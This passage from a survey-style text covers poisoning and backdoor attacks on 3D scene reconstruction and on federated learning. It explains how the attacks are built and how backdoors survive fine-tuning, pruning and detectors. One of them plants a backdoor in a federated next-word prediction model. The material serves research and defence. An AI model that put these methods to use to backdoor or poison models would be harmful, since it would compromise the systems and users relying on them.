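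## How poisoning works on 3D scenes and objects

Many 3D scenes begin as photographs. Someone walks around a room or a statue taking pictures with a phone, and software turns the pictures into a scene that people can view from any angle, including angles nobody photographed. *Poison-splat* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) names KIRI, Polycam and Spline among the companies that do this with images that users upload.

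The training data here are photographs of the scene, and there may be only a hundred of them, so an attacker can alter a far larger share than in the training set of an image generator. But because the photographs all show the same place, a false object in one of them contradicts the others. Much of the research on poisoning 3D scenes is about how to avoid that contradiction.

### From photographs to a scene

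A neural radiance field, or NeRF, is a neural network that stores one scene. Given a position in space and a viewing direction, it returns a colour $c$ and a density $\tau$, which measures how strongly the material at that position blocks light. To compute one pixel of an image, a program follows a ray from the camera into the scene, queries the network at $N$ points along the ray, and blends the colours:

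$$\hat C = \sum_{i=1}^{N} T_i\,\alpha_i\,c_i, \qquad \alpha_i = 1 - e^{-\tau_i \delta_i}, \qquad T_i = \prod_{j<i} (1-\alpha_j)$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the distance to the next point, $\alpha_i$ is the opacity of that stretch of the ray, and $T_i$ is the share of light that gets past everything in front of it. If the first point has an opacity of 0.9, everything behind it can contribute at most a tenth of the pixel's colour. Training compares each computed pixel with the photographed one and adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference, summed over all the photographs.

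3D Gaussian splatting does the same job without a neural network. It stores a scene as soft, semi-transparent blobs, called Gaussians, each with a position, size, orientation, opacity and a colour that can vary with the viewing direction. A program projects the blobs onto the image, sorts them by depth and blends them with the same formula, where $\alpha_i$ is now a blob's opacity at a given pixel. Training adjusts the blobs until the computed images match the photographs. During training, the program also splits or copies a blob if the gradient of the error with respect to its position is still large, and deletes blobs that have become almost transparent. A detailed outdoor scene can end up with several million blobs.

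In their original forms, both methods fit a separate model to each scene. Developers train a feed-forward model once, on many scenes, and it then turns a few photographs of a new place into Gaussians in a single pass. Poisoning a single-scene model damages only that scene, but a backdoor in a feed-forward model can affect every scene its users make.

### False objects visible from one position

In *IPA-NeRF*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained NeRFs that show a false picture from one chosen camera position, which is the trigger, and the normal scene from everywhere else. They used eight synthetic objects, including a chair and a Lego model, with 100 training images each. The two false pictures, "Earth" and "Starry", looked nothing like the objects.

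The attack makes small changes to the training images from the other cameras, which together push the network towards the false picture at the chosen position. The false picture itself is never in the training set. To find the changes, the attack software copies the partly trained network, trains the copy towards the false picture, and uses the copy's output to alter the training images. It repeats this 1,000 times during one training run.

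This attack requires access to the half-trained network and the ability to revise the photographs during training. Someone who uploads photographs to a scanning service has neither, so the attacker would have to run the training or break into the computer that does. Jiang and colleagues describe the attack as working through small changes to the training set alone, which is true but slightly misleading because it leaves out this requirement.

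Researchers usually measure the result by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares two images pixel by pixel. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and MSE is the mean squared difference, then

$$\text{PSNR} = -10 \log_{10} \text{MSE}$$

in decibels (dB). At 20 dB the typical error is 10% of the brightness range, at 40 dB it is 1%, and a loss of 3 dB means that the squared error has doubled.

From the chosen position, the poisoned NeRFs matched "Earth" at an average of 25.1 dB and "Starry" at 19.3 dB. From ordinary test positions, they matched the real object at 26.9 dB for "Earth" and 26.1 dB for "Starry", compared with 29.8 dB for NeRFs trained on clean images. The squared error therefore roughly doubled at positions the attack was not supposed to affect. A developer who could compare the result with a clean version would notice the difference, but a user who saw only the poisoned version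 might take it for a mediocre scan. In further tests on scanned household objects, a box showed a gun when viewed from the chosen position.

An earlier study, *Shielding the Unseen* (2023), uses poisoning defensively, as Nightshade does. It alters NeRF training images to spoil the whole reconstruction, so people can share photographs of a place without making it easy for others to build a 3D copy.

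Gaussian splatting was harder to poison. In *StealthAttack*, Ke, Xie and colleagues (2025) adapted the IPA-NeRF method to it, but the false object scored 13.2 dB, the same as with no attack. They also tried the most obvious form of data poisoning, replacing the photograph from the chosen position with one that contains the false object. This failed in all seven scenes by their criterion for success, which required the false object to reach 25 dB and the other views to lose no more than 3 dB.

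One false photograph is not enough to plant an object in a scene. Suppose it shows a dog on a patch of floor, and 20 other photographs show the same patch empty. Dog-shaped Gaussians at that spot would reduce the error in one photograph and raise it in 20, so training removes them. All 21 photographs would fit if the Gaussians instead formed a dog in the empty space just in front of the camera that took the false photograph, outside the other cameras' fields of view. With an opacity of 0.9, they would block 90% of the light from the floor behind them in that photograph and appear in no other. Training probably doesn't produce this arrangement because it starts from a rough cloud of points computed from the photographs, and that cloud has no points in the empty space.

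When Ke and colleagues planted the missing points as well as using the altered photograph, the attack succeeded in six of the seven scenes. It succeeded in all seven when they also added random noise to the other photographs during training, which weakens the agreement between them. With the noise but not the points, the attack failed in every scene. So the attacker has to tamper with the starting points as well as a photograph, and for the most resistant scene with the training process too.

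The attack also works poorly where many cameras cover the same area. In a set of scenes with irregular camera paths, the false object averaged 29.9 dB from the least-covered positions but only 17.5 dB from the most-covered ones. On Tanks and Temples, another standard collection, the average was 21.3 dB, below the researchers' threshold for success. A creator can therefore make this attack harder, without special software, by photographing a place thoroughly from overlapping positions.

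*GaussTrap* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker has complete control. The attacker trains the scene and publishes the finished file, which other people download because building a large scene themselves takes too much time or hardware. The attack exploits the rule that adds Gaussians where the error is large. Training on the false picture produces a large error at the chosen position, so the program adds many tiny Gaussians there that reproduce the picture from that angle. Further training on the original photographs and on clean images of the surrounding views repairs the rest of the scene.

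The extra control produces a much sharper false picture. The table lists the main results but does not rank the attacks, because the scenes and false pictures differed and Ke and colleagues scored only the area of the false object.

| Study | Test scenes | What the attacker alters | False picture | Ordinary test views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Eight synthetic objects, NeRF | Training images, repeatedly during training | 25.1 dB ("Earth"), 19.3 dB ("Starry") | 26.9 and 26.1 dB (clean: 29.8) |
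| Ke and colleagues | Seven real scenes, Gaussian splatting | One photograph, the starting points, noise during training | 27.0 dB | 27.8 dB (clean: 29.5) |
| Hong and colleagues | Real scenes from the same collection, Gaussian splatting | The entire training process | 37.7 dB | 26.0 dB |

Visitors to a virtual world move around, so they might come across the false picture by accident. Hong and colleagues measured how quickly it fades as the camera moves away from the chosen pose. At one degree away, the poisoned scene matched a clean one at only 17.8 dB, and at four degrees, at only 22.4 dB. The false picture therefore leaves traces over several degrees, which helps a reviewer who happens to look in the right area, but a scene has a great many possible camera positions. An attacker could choose the spot where visitors first arrive, and a reviewer who inspected the scene only from elsewhere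 might find nothing wrong.

Cleaning the file is difficult. After 1,000 further training steps on clean photographs, the false picture was still there, and the quality of ordinary test views had fallen from 28.0 to 25.5 dB. When Hong and colleagues deleted 40% of the Gaussians, the false picture still scored about 30.5 dB. Looking for an unusually large file would not reveal the attack either, since the poisoned scene they measured had fewer Gaussians than the clean one, about 727,000 against 973,000.

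The failure of retraining is a limited problem because anyone with clean photographs of the scene can rebuild it from scratch, which took about 17 minutes in the researchers' timing test. The people at risk downloaded a scene without its photographs, so they could not have retrained it anyway.

### Photographs that make a scene expensive

Lu and colleagues' attack targets the computation needed for training rather than the content of the scene. It requires only altered photographs, so an ordinary customer of a scanning service could carry it out more easily than any of the three attacks in the table.

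Gaussian splatting uses more Gaussians for rough, detailed surfaces than for smooth ones, which takes more memory and time. The altered photographs contain fine false texture, which the program tries to reproduce. The texture has to match across the photographs. When Lu and colleagues roughened each picture separately, the details did not line up in 3D and the program added fewer Gaussians. It added more when they built their own model of the scene, roughened it, and rendered the altered pictures from it.

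The next table shows three of their scenes, with each pixel changed by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. The figures come from one high-end graphics processor.

| Scene | Gaussians, clean → poisoned | Peak memory | Training time | Images drawn per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room | 1.5 → 7.1 million | 12 → 46 GB | 25 → 48 minutes | 154 → 35 |
| Hot dog (synthetic) | 0.19 → 1.1 million | 3.3 → 30 GB | 8.6 → 17 minutes | 443 → 69 |
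| Courthouse | 0.60 → 0.73 million | 11 → 13 GB | 13.8 → 14.5 minutes | 284 → 220 |

The effect on the courthouse was slight, but the other two scenes would no longer fit on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory, so the service would crash or have to move the job to a larger machine. With no limit on the changes to the photographs, memory use for a synthetic ship rose from under 4 GB to about 80 GB, although the photographs then looked wrong. The images with limited changes also raised peak memory by 21–60% on Scaffold-GS, a variant that the attack was not designed for.

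The last column of the table matters for virtual worlds because a poisoned scene remains slower to render after training. A scene that ran smoothly at 154 images a second may stutter in a headset at 35, especially since a headset has to draw a separate image for each eye.

A service could cap the number of Gaussians. Lu and colleagues tried this and found that the reconstruction lost much of its real detail, because the program cannot distinguish false texture from true. A cap would still keep the server running, and a service might reasonably accept a worse scene for one customer to protect the rest. This would be a bad trade-off if that customer were honest and an attacker had altered the photographs on their way to the service.

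### Backdoors in reusable models

*GhostSplat* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) planted a backdoor in feed-forward models, where it can affect scenes the attacker has never seen. The attacker downloads a public model, trains it further on a mix of clean and poisoned examples, and republishes it, perhaps as an improved version. When the input photographs contain a faint, fixed pattern, the model adds an object to the scene or removes part of it. Otherwise it works normally.

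The attacker therefore has to persuade someone to use the altered model, as with the poisoned adapters in the previous section, and also add the pattern to that person's photographs while a program captures, prepares or sends them. The second step is difficult. Gao and colleagues tested only patterns added digitally, not, for example, a pattern printed on a wall.

The researchers attacked three models, pixelSplat, MVSplat and DepthSplat, using RealEstate10K, a dataset of property walkthroughs, and ACID, a dataset of aerial footage of coastlines. They gave each model two photographs per scene and tested it on scenes left out of the poisoned training.

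| Model and dataset | Effect | Test scenes | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| pixelSplat, RealEstate10K | Insert an object | 200 | 96% |
| pixelSplat, RealEstate10K | Delete part of the scene | 20 | 100% |
| DepthSplat, RealEstate10K | Insert an object | 38 | 79% |
| MVSplat, RealEstate10K | Insert an object | 40 | 75% |
| pixelSplat, ACID | Insert an object | 13 | 77% |
| MVSplat, ACID | Insert an object | 20 | 67% |

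The 96% comes from the strongest insertion setting, and the 100% for deletion was measured on 20 scenes. An attack that worked 86% of the time would succeed on all 20 scenes in about 5% of such tests. No model showed the false content on clean photographs.

Most of what the models inserted was also only loosely an object. In the main test it was a patch of colour in the right place, and the researchers counted a scene as a success if the patch stood out clearly enough from its surroundings. A partly transparent sign worked in about 70% of scenes, but its lettering was blurred. An attacker who wanted a readable slogan or logo would do better with a poisoned image generator.

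Deletion is more worrying because it changes the scene's shape as well as its colours. The backdoor opened a hole where the chosen part of the scene had been and raised the measured depth there by a median of 1,200%. A virtual world that used this depth to decide where avatars can walk might let them step through a wall, although Gao and colleagues did not test any software that relies on the depth.

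The attack needed far more poison than most of the text and image attacks in the previous section. In a test limited to 4,000 training steps, it failed completely with 5% or 10% of the data poisoned, succeeded in 75% of cases with 25% poisoned, and succeeded in 90% with half poisoned. A higher share also puts more poisoned examples into those 4,000 steps, so a smaller share might work in a longer run. Still, as with the logo that needs no trigger word, poisoning 25% of the data is realistic only for someone who assembles the training set.

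### Why the false object has to agree across views

A feed-forward model has to work out how far away each pixel is. For every candidate depth $d$, it computes a score $C(p,d)$ for how well pixel $p$ in one photograph matches the point in the other photograph where the same surface would appear if $d$ were right. In simplified form, its estimate is a weighted average of the candidates:

$$\text{depth}(p) = \sum_d w_d\, d, \qquad w_d = \frac{e^{C(p,d)/\lambda}}{\sum_{d'} e^{C(p,d')/\lambda}}$$

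The constant $\lambda$ sets how strongly the best match dominates. According to Gao and colleagues, the poisoned model reacts to the pattern by raising the score of a false depth, and so puts Gaussians where nothing exists. When they checked this inside MVSplat, the pattern raised the total weight on depths close to the false one from 1.5% to 8.2% at the location of the false object, but it did not activate the public model. The attack also failed more often when the two cameras were far apart. Their viewing angles differed by an average of 21 degrees in the failures and 7 degrees in the successes, which is consistent with the attack depending on matching.

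The model outputs a single set of Gaussians, and every view of the scene comes from that set. If the poisoned examples show the false object in the same 3D position from every angle, some set of Gaussians can reproduce them all, but if the object appears in one view and is missing from a nearly identical one, no set that the model can produce will fit both. Gao and colleagues compared these two cases using the same pattern, training and pair of target views. The consistent object appeared in all 11 new views they checked, and the inconsistent one appeared in none.

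This is compatible with IPA-NeRF and GaussTrap, whose false pictures appear from one position only. Those attacks can rearrange an entire scene around one camera, for instance by adding thousands of tiny Gaussians that line up only when seen from that position. A feed-forward model places its Gaussians according to the depths it estimates for the input photographs, so it has much less freedom to rearrange them. The two target views in the experiment were also only about 0.2 degrees apart, measured from the object. Gao and colleagues limit their conclusion to such narrow angles and to models whose colours change only gradually with the viewing direction.

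The same fact defeats one natural defence. An operator might render a scene from several positions and correct anything on which the views disagree. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the collection of all sets of images that a single scene can produce. A defence that relies only on agreement replaces the images $y$ with the closest set in that collection:

$$D(y) = \arg\min_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert y - m \rVert$$

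The images from a feed-forward model already come from a single scene, so $y$ belongs to $\mathcal{M}$, the closest set is $y$ itself, and $D(y) = y$. The defence therefore changes nothing, whether or not the scene is genuine. Gao and colleagues used a filter that takes the median across five views. The filter always removed an object pasted into a single view, but the backdoor's success rate stayed at 98%.

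### Removing the backdoor

Other defences use information beyond agreement between views. Gao and colleagues tested several on one poisoned pixelSplat model, where the attack initially succeeded about 98% of the time.

| Defence | Attack success afterwards | Loss of quality on clean photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Median across five views | 98% | not applicable |
| Filter that blocks the trigger pattern | 0%, but 90% with a shifted pattern | 5.9 dB |
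| Pruning network units that clean inputs rarely activate | about 90% | 11 dB |
| Mild fine-tuning on clean data | 60–80% | none |
| Stronger fine-tuning on clean data | 0% | none |

Two general backdoor detectors, which other researchers had designed for image classifiers, also failed; one of them reconstructed the wrong trigger.

Only the stronger fine-tuning, with three times the learning rate of the mild version, succeeded completely. A studio that downloads a feed-forward model could retrain it this way on a public dataset before use. But the evidence comes from one model, and an attacker who expected the retraining might build a backdoor that survives it. A studio could also easily stop too early, because after mild fine-tuning the attack still worked in most cases and could not be detected from the quality of clean scenes.

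Comparing the model with the original public version may also help, if the studio can get the original from a trustworthy source. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical to the real photograph, DepthSplat's score on clean inputs fell from 0.940 to 0.897 after poisoning. But MVSplat's fell only from 0.912 to 0.911, a drop too small to raise suspicion. A studio that has the original model would do better to use it.

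Another possible defense is to protect the input photographs, because the backdoor needs its pattern to be in them. When only the first of the two photographs had the pattern, the false object appeared in 56% of views, and when only the second had it, in 5%. A studio that controls its photographs from the camera to the model gives an attacker little opportunity to add the pattern. A platform that accepts uploads lacks that control, and the uploader may be the attacker. Such an attacker would gain nothing by using the backdoor to add an object they could have photographed, but it might get a scene past a moderation filter that checks only the photographs and not the finished scene.

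### Text-to-3D models, avatars, motion and voices

Virtual worlds also need objects that can't be photographed, which text-to-3D generators create from written descriptions. *OBJVanish* (2025) describes these systems as typically combining prompt control with 3D reconstruction from several views, using a NeRF, Gaussians or a triangle mesh. The study searches for prompts that produce objects laser-based detectors overlook, which is an evasion attack rather than poisoning.

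Two searches of research preprints found no study of poisoning the training data of a text-to-3D generator, but two searches are too few to rule one out. They also did not cover generators of avatars, motion or voices. None of the experiments above tested such a generator either, so their success rates should not be applied to a talking avatar or a library of dance moves.

Some text-to-3D generators first make images of an object from several sides and then reconstruct the object from those images. An attacker could poison the image model in such a generator with the methods of the previous section. A logo on a backpack, for example, could survive the reconstruction if the image model always put it on the same side, but would probably blur or vanish if its position changed from image to image. These expectations follow from how the systems work and have not been tested.

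Gaussian splatting is hard to poison because the attacker has to make the altered images consistent from every angle. Generators that learn directly from 3D files, such as Roblox's Cube, would not have even this protection, because a planted 3D model with a logo on its side is already consistent from every angle.

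## How poisoned gradients steer a jointly trained model

In federated learning, an attacker who controls a single client can scale up that client's update until it determines the resulting shared model. Most experiments on this attack used image classifiers or next-word prediction models, not content generators.

### Overwriting the average

When $K$ clients take part in a round with equal weight, federated averaging adds $1/K$ of each update to the shared model. Suppose that an attacker who controls one client, $a$, has trained a model $X$ that does everything the shared model does but also contains a backdoor. If the attacker sends the honest difference, $X - \theta^r$, averaging shrinks it to $1/K$ of its size. If they multiply the difference by $K$ and send $\Delta_a = K(X - \theta^r)$, the new model is

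$$\theta^{r+1} = \theta^{r} + \frac{1}{K}\,K(X - \theta^{r}) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k \neq a}\Delta_k = X + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k \neq a}\Delta_k$$

The old model has dropped out. The server now has the attacker's model plus one almost normal round of honest training.

Suppose an attacker in a round with 100 clients wants to raise a single parameter from 2.00 to 2.50. Because the server averages the updates, an unscaled update of +0.50 would move the parameter by only 0.005, while an update of +50 would move it by the full 0.50. If the other 99 clients send +0.01 on average, the parameter ends at 2.51, close to the attacker's target. Early in training, they might send +0.30 on average, which would take the parameter to about 2.80, and the backdoor might not survive.

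Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues introduced this attack, which they called model replacement, in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018). It works best when the shared model has almost finished learning, because by then the honest updates mostly cancel each other out.

The researchers first tried the attack on an image classifier that 100 simulated clients trained on CIFAR-10, ten per round. The backdoor made the classifier label certain cars, such as green ones or ones in front of a striped wall, as birds. After one poisoned update from one client, the classifier mislabelled these cars almost every time, while its accuracy on other pictures did not change. A client that trained on the mislabelled cars but did not scale up its update could not plant the backdoor in one round. The researchers measured the near-perfect success rate on rotated and cropped copies of only three photographs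 per backdoor, so it is weaker evidence than it seems.

Their other test used a model that predicted the next word in Reddit posts, with each of 83,293 Reddit users as a client. The attacker wanted the model to end certain sentences with a chosen word, such as "Bing" after "search online using". The same attack could put advertising into the words a virtual world suggests to players as they type. By controlling 0.01% of the clients, or about 8, the attacker got the chosen word 50% of the time on average. The model's accuracy on ordinary text was never above 20%.

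Eight clients among more than 80,000 could do this because the server selected only 100 clients per round, so the attacker had to outweigh only those. At that rate, the server would select one of the eight about once in the experiment's 100 rounds.

An attacker who used only poisoned data needed at least 50 times as many clients as one who used model replacement. The number is 400 in the paper's introduction, but in the results section it is 2.5% of the participants, which would be about 2,000.

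The scaling factor depends on the weight of one update, which is not always one divided by the number of clients in the round. In the image test, ten clients took part in each round, but the server applied only a tenth of their average change. Each update therefore had a weight of one hundredth, and the attacker had to multiply its update by 100.

An update 100 times the normal size should be easy to spot, and a server that limits update size will stop the simplest version of the attack. Bagdasaryan and colleagues therefore also tested versions that made the false update look more ordinary. Secure aggregation would make such disguises unnecessary because it hides individual updates from the server.

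### Small shifts in the same direction

An attacker who controls several clients over many rounds can steer the model with small updates. Honest updates vary because people's data differ, so a false update can stay within that normal spread.

Suppose that, for one parameter, the honest updates typically lie a distance $\sigma$ from their average, and each malicious client sends that average plus $\sigma$. Many honest updates are just as far from the average, but they fall on both sides of it, so their differences mostly cancel, while the malicious updates all push the parameter in the same direction.

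A server also can't detect these false updates by checking only how far each update lies from the average. In a model with $D$ parameters, a typical honest update lies about $\sigma\sqrt{D}$ from the average, and so does a false one that is off by $\sigma$ in every parameter.

The honest clients do push back. If the parameter is a distance $d$ from the value that suits their data, their updates reduce that distance by some fraction $c$ in each round. When a share $f$ of the clients is malicious and each adds a shift $s$, the distance changes as follows:

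$$d_{r+1} = (1-c)\,d_r + f s$$

The parameter stops moving when the two effects balance, at $d = fs/c$. With 10 malicious clients in 100, a shift of $\sigma$ and $c = 0.05$, it moves by $0.1\sigma$ in the first round and settles $2\sigma$ from its proper value. If the parameter hardly affects how well the model fits the honest data, and $c$ is only 0.001, it can drift as far as $100\sigma$. Real networks are more complicated, but the calculation shows why many small shifts can add up to a large change. Poisoned image generators follow the same pattern, in that a behaviour is easier to change when few honest examples involve it.

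Three attacks established this approach. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) changes the malicious clients' training objective so that the altered model stays close to the shared one. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2020) works out which direction of change in each parameter would take the shared model the wrong way. (In computing, "Byzantine" participants are those who may behave in any way.) *Manipulating the Byzantine* (Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2021) looks for the false update that differs most from the honest ones. According to *Maximizing Uncertainty for Federated learning via Bayesian Optimisation-based Model Poisoning* (Aristodemou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), all of these attacks change gradients and pursue a single objective.

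To stay within the normal spread, the attacker has to know roughly what it is. In *Fake or Compromised?*, Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) describe a strong attack that averages the honest updates available to the attacker, then adds the largest harmful change that the server's aggregation rule will accept. The attacker can compute those honest updates from the real data on the devices they control. On a wireless network, they may also overhear the models that other clients transmit, as Wan, Qu and colleagues (2023) warn in *Data and Model Poisoning Backdoor Attacks on Wireless Federated Learning*. Headsets usually connect by radio, so they could be exposed to this unless their transmissions are properly encrypted.

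### Why backdoors fade

When the attacker leaves, the term $fs$ disappears and only the honest clients' correction remains:

$$d_r = (1-c)^r\, d_0$$

Half of the planted change is gone after about 14 rounds when $c = 0.05$, and after about 700 rounds when $c = 0.001$. A backdoor should therefore fade quickly if honest data contradict it and slowly if honest data rarely involve it.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues found broadly the same in their experiments. The backdoor for green cars did not last as long as the one for cars in front of striped walls, probably because green cars are more like the pictures that honest clients had. Sentence backdoors faded quickly if the sentence began with common words, such as "like driving", or ended with a fairly rare one, such as "Jeep". Even so, that weak sentence backdoor still worked more than 20 rounds after a single false update.

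The image classifier's backdoor accuracy fell soon after the attack and then rose again, although the attacker sent nothing more. The formula does not predict this. Bagdasaryan and colleagues explain that the attacker had used small training steps to find a backdoored model close to the shared one. The honest clients' larger steps moved the model out of this small region, but later training often brought it back to a version that contained the backdoor.

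The word-prediction model showed no such dip. About 94% of its parameters were numbers representing individual words, and each client changed only the numbers for words in its own posts, so few clients changed the parameters associated with a rare sentence. In a virtual world, a backdoor tied to an invented place name might also last, because most players would never type the name.

An attacker can also rejoin the training later. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that an attacker who controlled under 1% of the clients could keep the backdoor in place without lowering the model's accuracy on its main task. Many federated models keep training after release, which gives a malicious client more chances to take part.

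A backdoor's fading protects users only if training continues and they receive the newer versions. If a studio froze the model in the round after an attack and built it into a game, the backdoor would stay at full strength. Bagdasaryan and colleagues count an attack as successful if the backdoor works well for even one round. That standard suits a model that goes straight to users, but it overstates the attacker's success if the operator tests each version for several weeks before release.

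### Poisoned data compared with poisoned updates

On the image classifier, an attacker who scaled up false updates from 1% of the clients did as well as one who poisoned the data on 20% of them. Most of this difference comes from the averaging, which shrinks an ordinary-sized update so much that the honest clients can soon undo its effect.

In their survey of more than 200 papers, Wan and colleagues conclude that backdoors from false updates are stronger and harder to notice or remove than those from poisoned data, but take more effort to plant. A player might supply poisoned data just by behaving oddly in front of the headset's cameras, whereas sending a false update requires changing or replacing the headset's software.

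The routes are harder to compare across papers. *SoK* (2025), a benchmark of poisoning attacks and defences in federated learning, found that most research on false updates uses FedSGD, in which each client usually sends one gradient per round. Most research on poisoned data uses FedOpt, in which clients train for longer and the server applies their average change with a separate learning rate. If a false-update attack in one paper outperforms a poisoned-data attack in another, part of the difference may come from the training algorithm. Bagdasaryan and colleagues avoided this problem by testing both routes in the same system.

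### When poisoned data can do the same damage

Mozaffari and colleagues call sending false updates a strictly stronger attack than poisoning data. But an attacker who can only poison data may be less limited than this suggests, because the right data can sometimes produce the update the attacker wants.

A very simple model shows how. Linear regression predicts a number $y$ from an input $x$ as $\theta \cdot x$. If its loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta \cdot x - y)^2$, the gradient from one example is

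$$\nabla \ell = (\theta \cdot x - y)\, x$$

An attacker who wants this gradient to equal some vector $g$ can choose $x = g$ and $y = \theta \cdot g - 1$. The bracket is then 1 and the gradient is exactly $g$. Unmodified training software would send the attacker's update after training on this example. However, $\theta$ changes from round to round, so the attacker would need a new example each time. The example might also contain impossible values, such as a pixel brighter than the image format allows.

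Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, proved a more general result for personalised federated learning. In this kind of system, every participant $n$ has a model $\theta_n$ of their own, and a shared model $\rho$ connects them. In simplified form, training minimises

$$\sum_n \left[ L_n(\theta_n) + \lambda \lVert \theta_n - \rho \rVert^2 \right]$$

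The loss $L_n$ fits each personal model to its owner's data, and the constant $\lambda$ sets how strongly the personal models and the shared model $\rho$ pull on each other. A participant affects the others only through their personal model's pull on $\rho$. If an attacker sends false gradients that converge to a steady pull, some personal model would exert the same pull. The attacker can work out which model that is and supply data that fit it.

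The proof assumes that the system learns well from honest people, meaning that a participant who provides enough data ends up with a personal model close to the one that generated those data. Farhadkhani and colleagues showed that linear and logistic regression meet this condition. The operator of a personalised service would also want this property, so can't easily give it up to stop the attack. To distort a shared model of avatar preferences, an attacker could invent a person with extreme tastes and rate thousands of avatars as that person would.

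The same proof is not available for neural networks. In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) instead used a computer to search for examples whose gradients resembled a chosen malicious gradient. In what they describe as a worst-case scenario, poisoning as little as 1% of the data reduced a neural network's performance to the level of random guessing.

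Locking down the software on headsets would therefore give limited protection, because the owner would still control what the cameras and microphones record. It is unclear how well the method would work on a diffusion model. Training adds new random noise to an image each time the image is used, so the same poisoned image gives a different gradient at every step, and the attacker could match the desired gradient only on average.

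### An attack with the metaverse as its motive

Aristodemou, Liu and colleagues (2023) present virtual worlds as the motivation for one attack of this kind. *Bayesian Optimization-Driven Adversarial Poisoning Attacks Against Distributed Learning* opens by describing the metaverse as the next stage of the internet, with services in health care, education and entertainment that will need to analyse large amounts of private data. Bayesian optimisation is a way of searching by trial and error when each trial takes a lot of time or computation. A program keeps a running estimate of how the result depends on the settings and uses it to choose the next trial.

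The 2025 paper by the same lead author develops the idea into an attack called Delphi, which is meant to lower a model's confidence in its predictions. A malicious client changes a few units in the first hidden layer of its local model, searching for values that spread the predicted probabilities more evenly across the classes. The target was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which six clients trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The experiments did not involve content generation or virtual-world data.

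Aristodemou and colleagues report that Delphi halved the classifier's average confidence in federated training. Their attack on a centrally trained classifier cut its accuracy from 77% to 24% on CIFAR-10 and from 52% to 14% on CIFAR-100. The federated attack was less reliable. When all six clients had similar data and the attackers changed the same units in every round, the shared model was no different from a clean one.

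The paper also derives an upper limit on the attack's effectiveness, but a defender should not rely on it. The derivation treats the average of a squared quantity as the square of its average, which is correct only if the quantity never varies, and the measured effect exceeded the limit in early rounds of the experiments.

One to three of the six clients were attackers, or 17% to 50%. A group of six game studios might include one malicious member, but it is a much stronger assumption that attackers control half the headsets on a large platform.

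### How many malicious clients are realistic

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2022) made this objection to the whole field in *Back to the Drawing Board*. They argue that an attacker can realistically compromise only a tiny share of the millions of devices in a production system, because taking over real devices is expensive. They found that most attacks do little damage at such shares, even if the server uses only simple defences that need little computation.

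Most experiments at the time were small. *SparseFed* (2021), a study of one defence, noted that earlier work had mostly simulated tens to hundreds of devices, and it included a test with tens of thousands. The earlier word-prediction test by Bagdasaryan and colleagues was an exception, with 83,293 clients.

An attacker may not need to take over real devices, however. Mozaffari and colleagues divide the research into studies in which the attacker compromises under 1% of the real clients and studies in which the attacker adds fake clients until they make up more than 10% of the total. Fake clients are easy to create in large numbers because one computer can simulate many phones. In an attack called MPAF, the fake clients need no training data. Each takes a randomly initialised model $\theta'$, which is almost useless, and sends $\lambda(\theta' - \theta^r)$. This is the model-replacement formula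 with a different target and $\lambda$ as the scaling factor.

Mozaffari and colleagues accept that well-protected services such as Google's keyboard and Apple's Siri can keep large numbers of fake clients out. They consider applications built on other companies' code and social networks that already have many fake accounts more vulnerable. They also propose an attack that combines fake clients with a few compromised real devices. The attacker trains a diffusion model on the data from those devices, and the fake clients use its generated images to prepare more convincing false updates. The tests of this attack targeted image classifiers, with the diffusion model serving only as the attacker's tool.

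An attacker who wants to add a thousand clients to a virtual world's training may have to open a thousand accounts if the training runs through a free app. If the world trains only on headsets whose hardware can prove their identity, the attacker has to buy or hijack a thousand of them.

The share of participants an attacker needs also depends on the attacker's aim. *Back to the Drawing Board* studied attacks that lower a model's accuracy on everything. These need a large share because they have to overcome corrections from almost every honest client. Honest clients correct a backdoor on a rare input much less, as the very different shares in the table suggest.

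| Study | What the researchers attacked | Malicious share of clients | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bagdasaryan and colleagues | Next-word predictor | 0.01% | Backdoor |
| Bagdasaryan and colleagues | Image classifier | 1% | Backdoor |
| Aristodemou and colleagues | Image classifier | 17–50% | Low confidence in all answers |

Recent backdoor studies cover a similar range of attacker shares. *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning* (Neves, 2025) reports that an attacker with only 0.1% of the clients can succeed if the attack continues for enough rounds. *Beyond Corner Patches* (Herath, Zhao and Bagchi, 2026) assumes a much larger share, 10–20%, but uses more realistic triggers. Earlier studies mostly used an artificial patch in the corner of a picture, whereas this one used objects that might naturally appear there, such as sunglasses on a face. It reports high success rates against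 classifiers of hair colour and traffic signs. Avatars can wear sunglasses too, although the faces in the experiment were photographs.

These results only partly answer the objection. They show that a small share can be enough for a backdoor, but not that it could destroy a large production model. The reassuring part of the argument also assumes that operators use the simple defences. Mozaffari and colleagues write that plain averaging is the only aggregation rule that federated applications use in practice. Under that rule, a single scaled-up update can overwrite the shared model.

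The number of participants training a virtual-world model affects what share of them could plausibly be malicious. If a platform has a million headsets, 1,000 of them malicious, and selects 100 for each round, on average one malicious headset would take part every ten rounds. If five studios train a model together and an intruder breaks into one of them, 20% of the clients are malicious in every round. Malicious shares that look unrealistic for headsets are therefore plausible for studios, even though a studio is harder to break into and has a contract with the others.

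In 2023, Wan and colleagues knew of no widely reported backdoor attack on wireless federated learning. The lack of reports is weak evidence that such attacks were rare, because a successful backdoor may go unnoticed.

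## What happens when federated image generators are poisoned

In the few published experiments on federated image generators, malicious clients ruined the shared model's pictures, made it draw one thing when asked for another, or hid stolen images inside it. These generators were much simpler than the tools virtual-world builders use, and none took written descriptions as input.

### Why classifier results may not apply to generators

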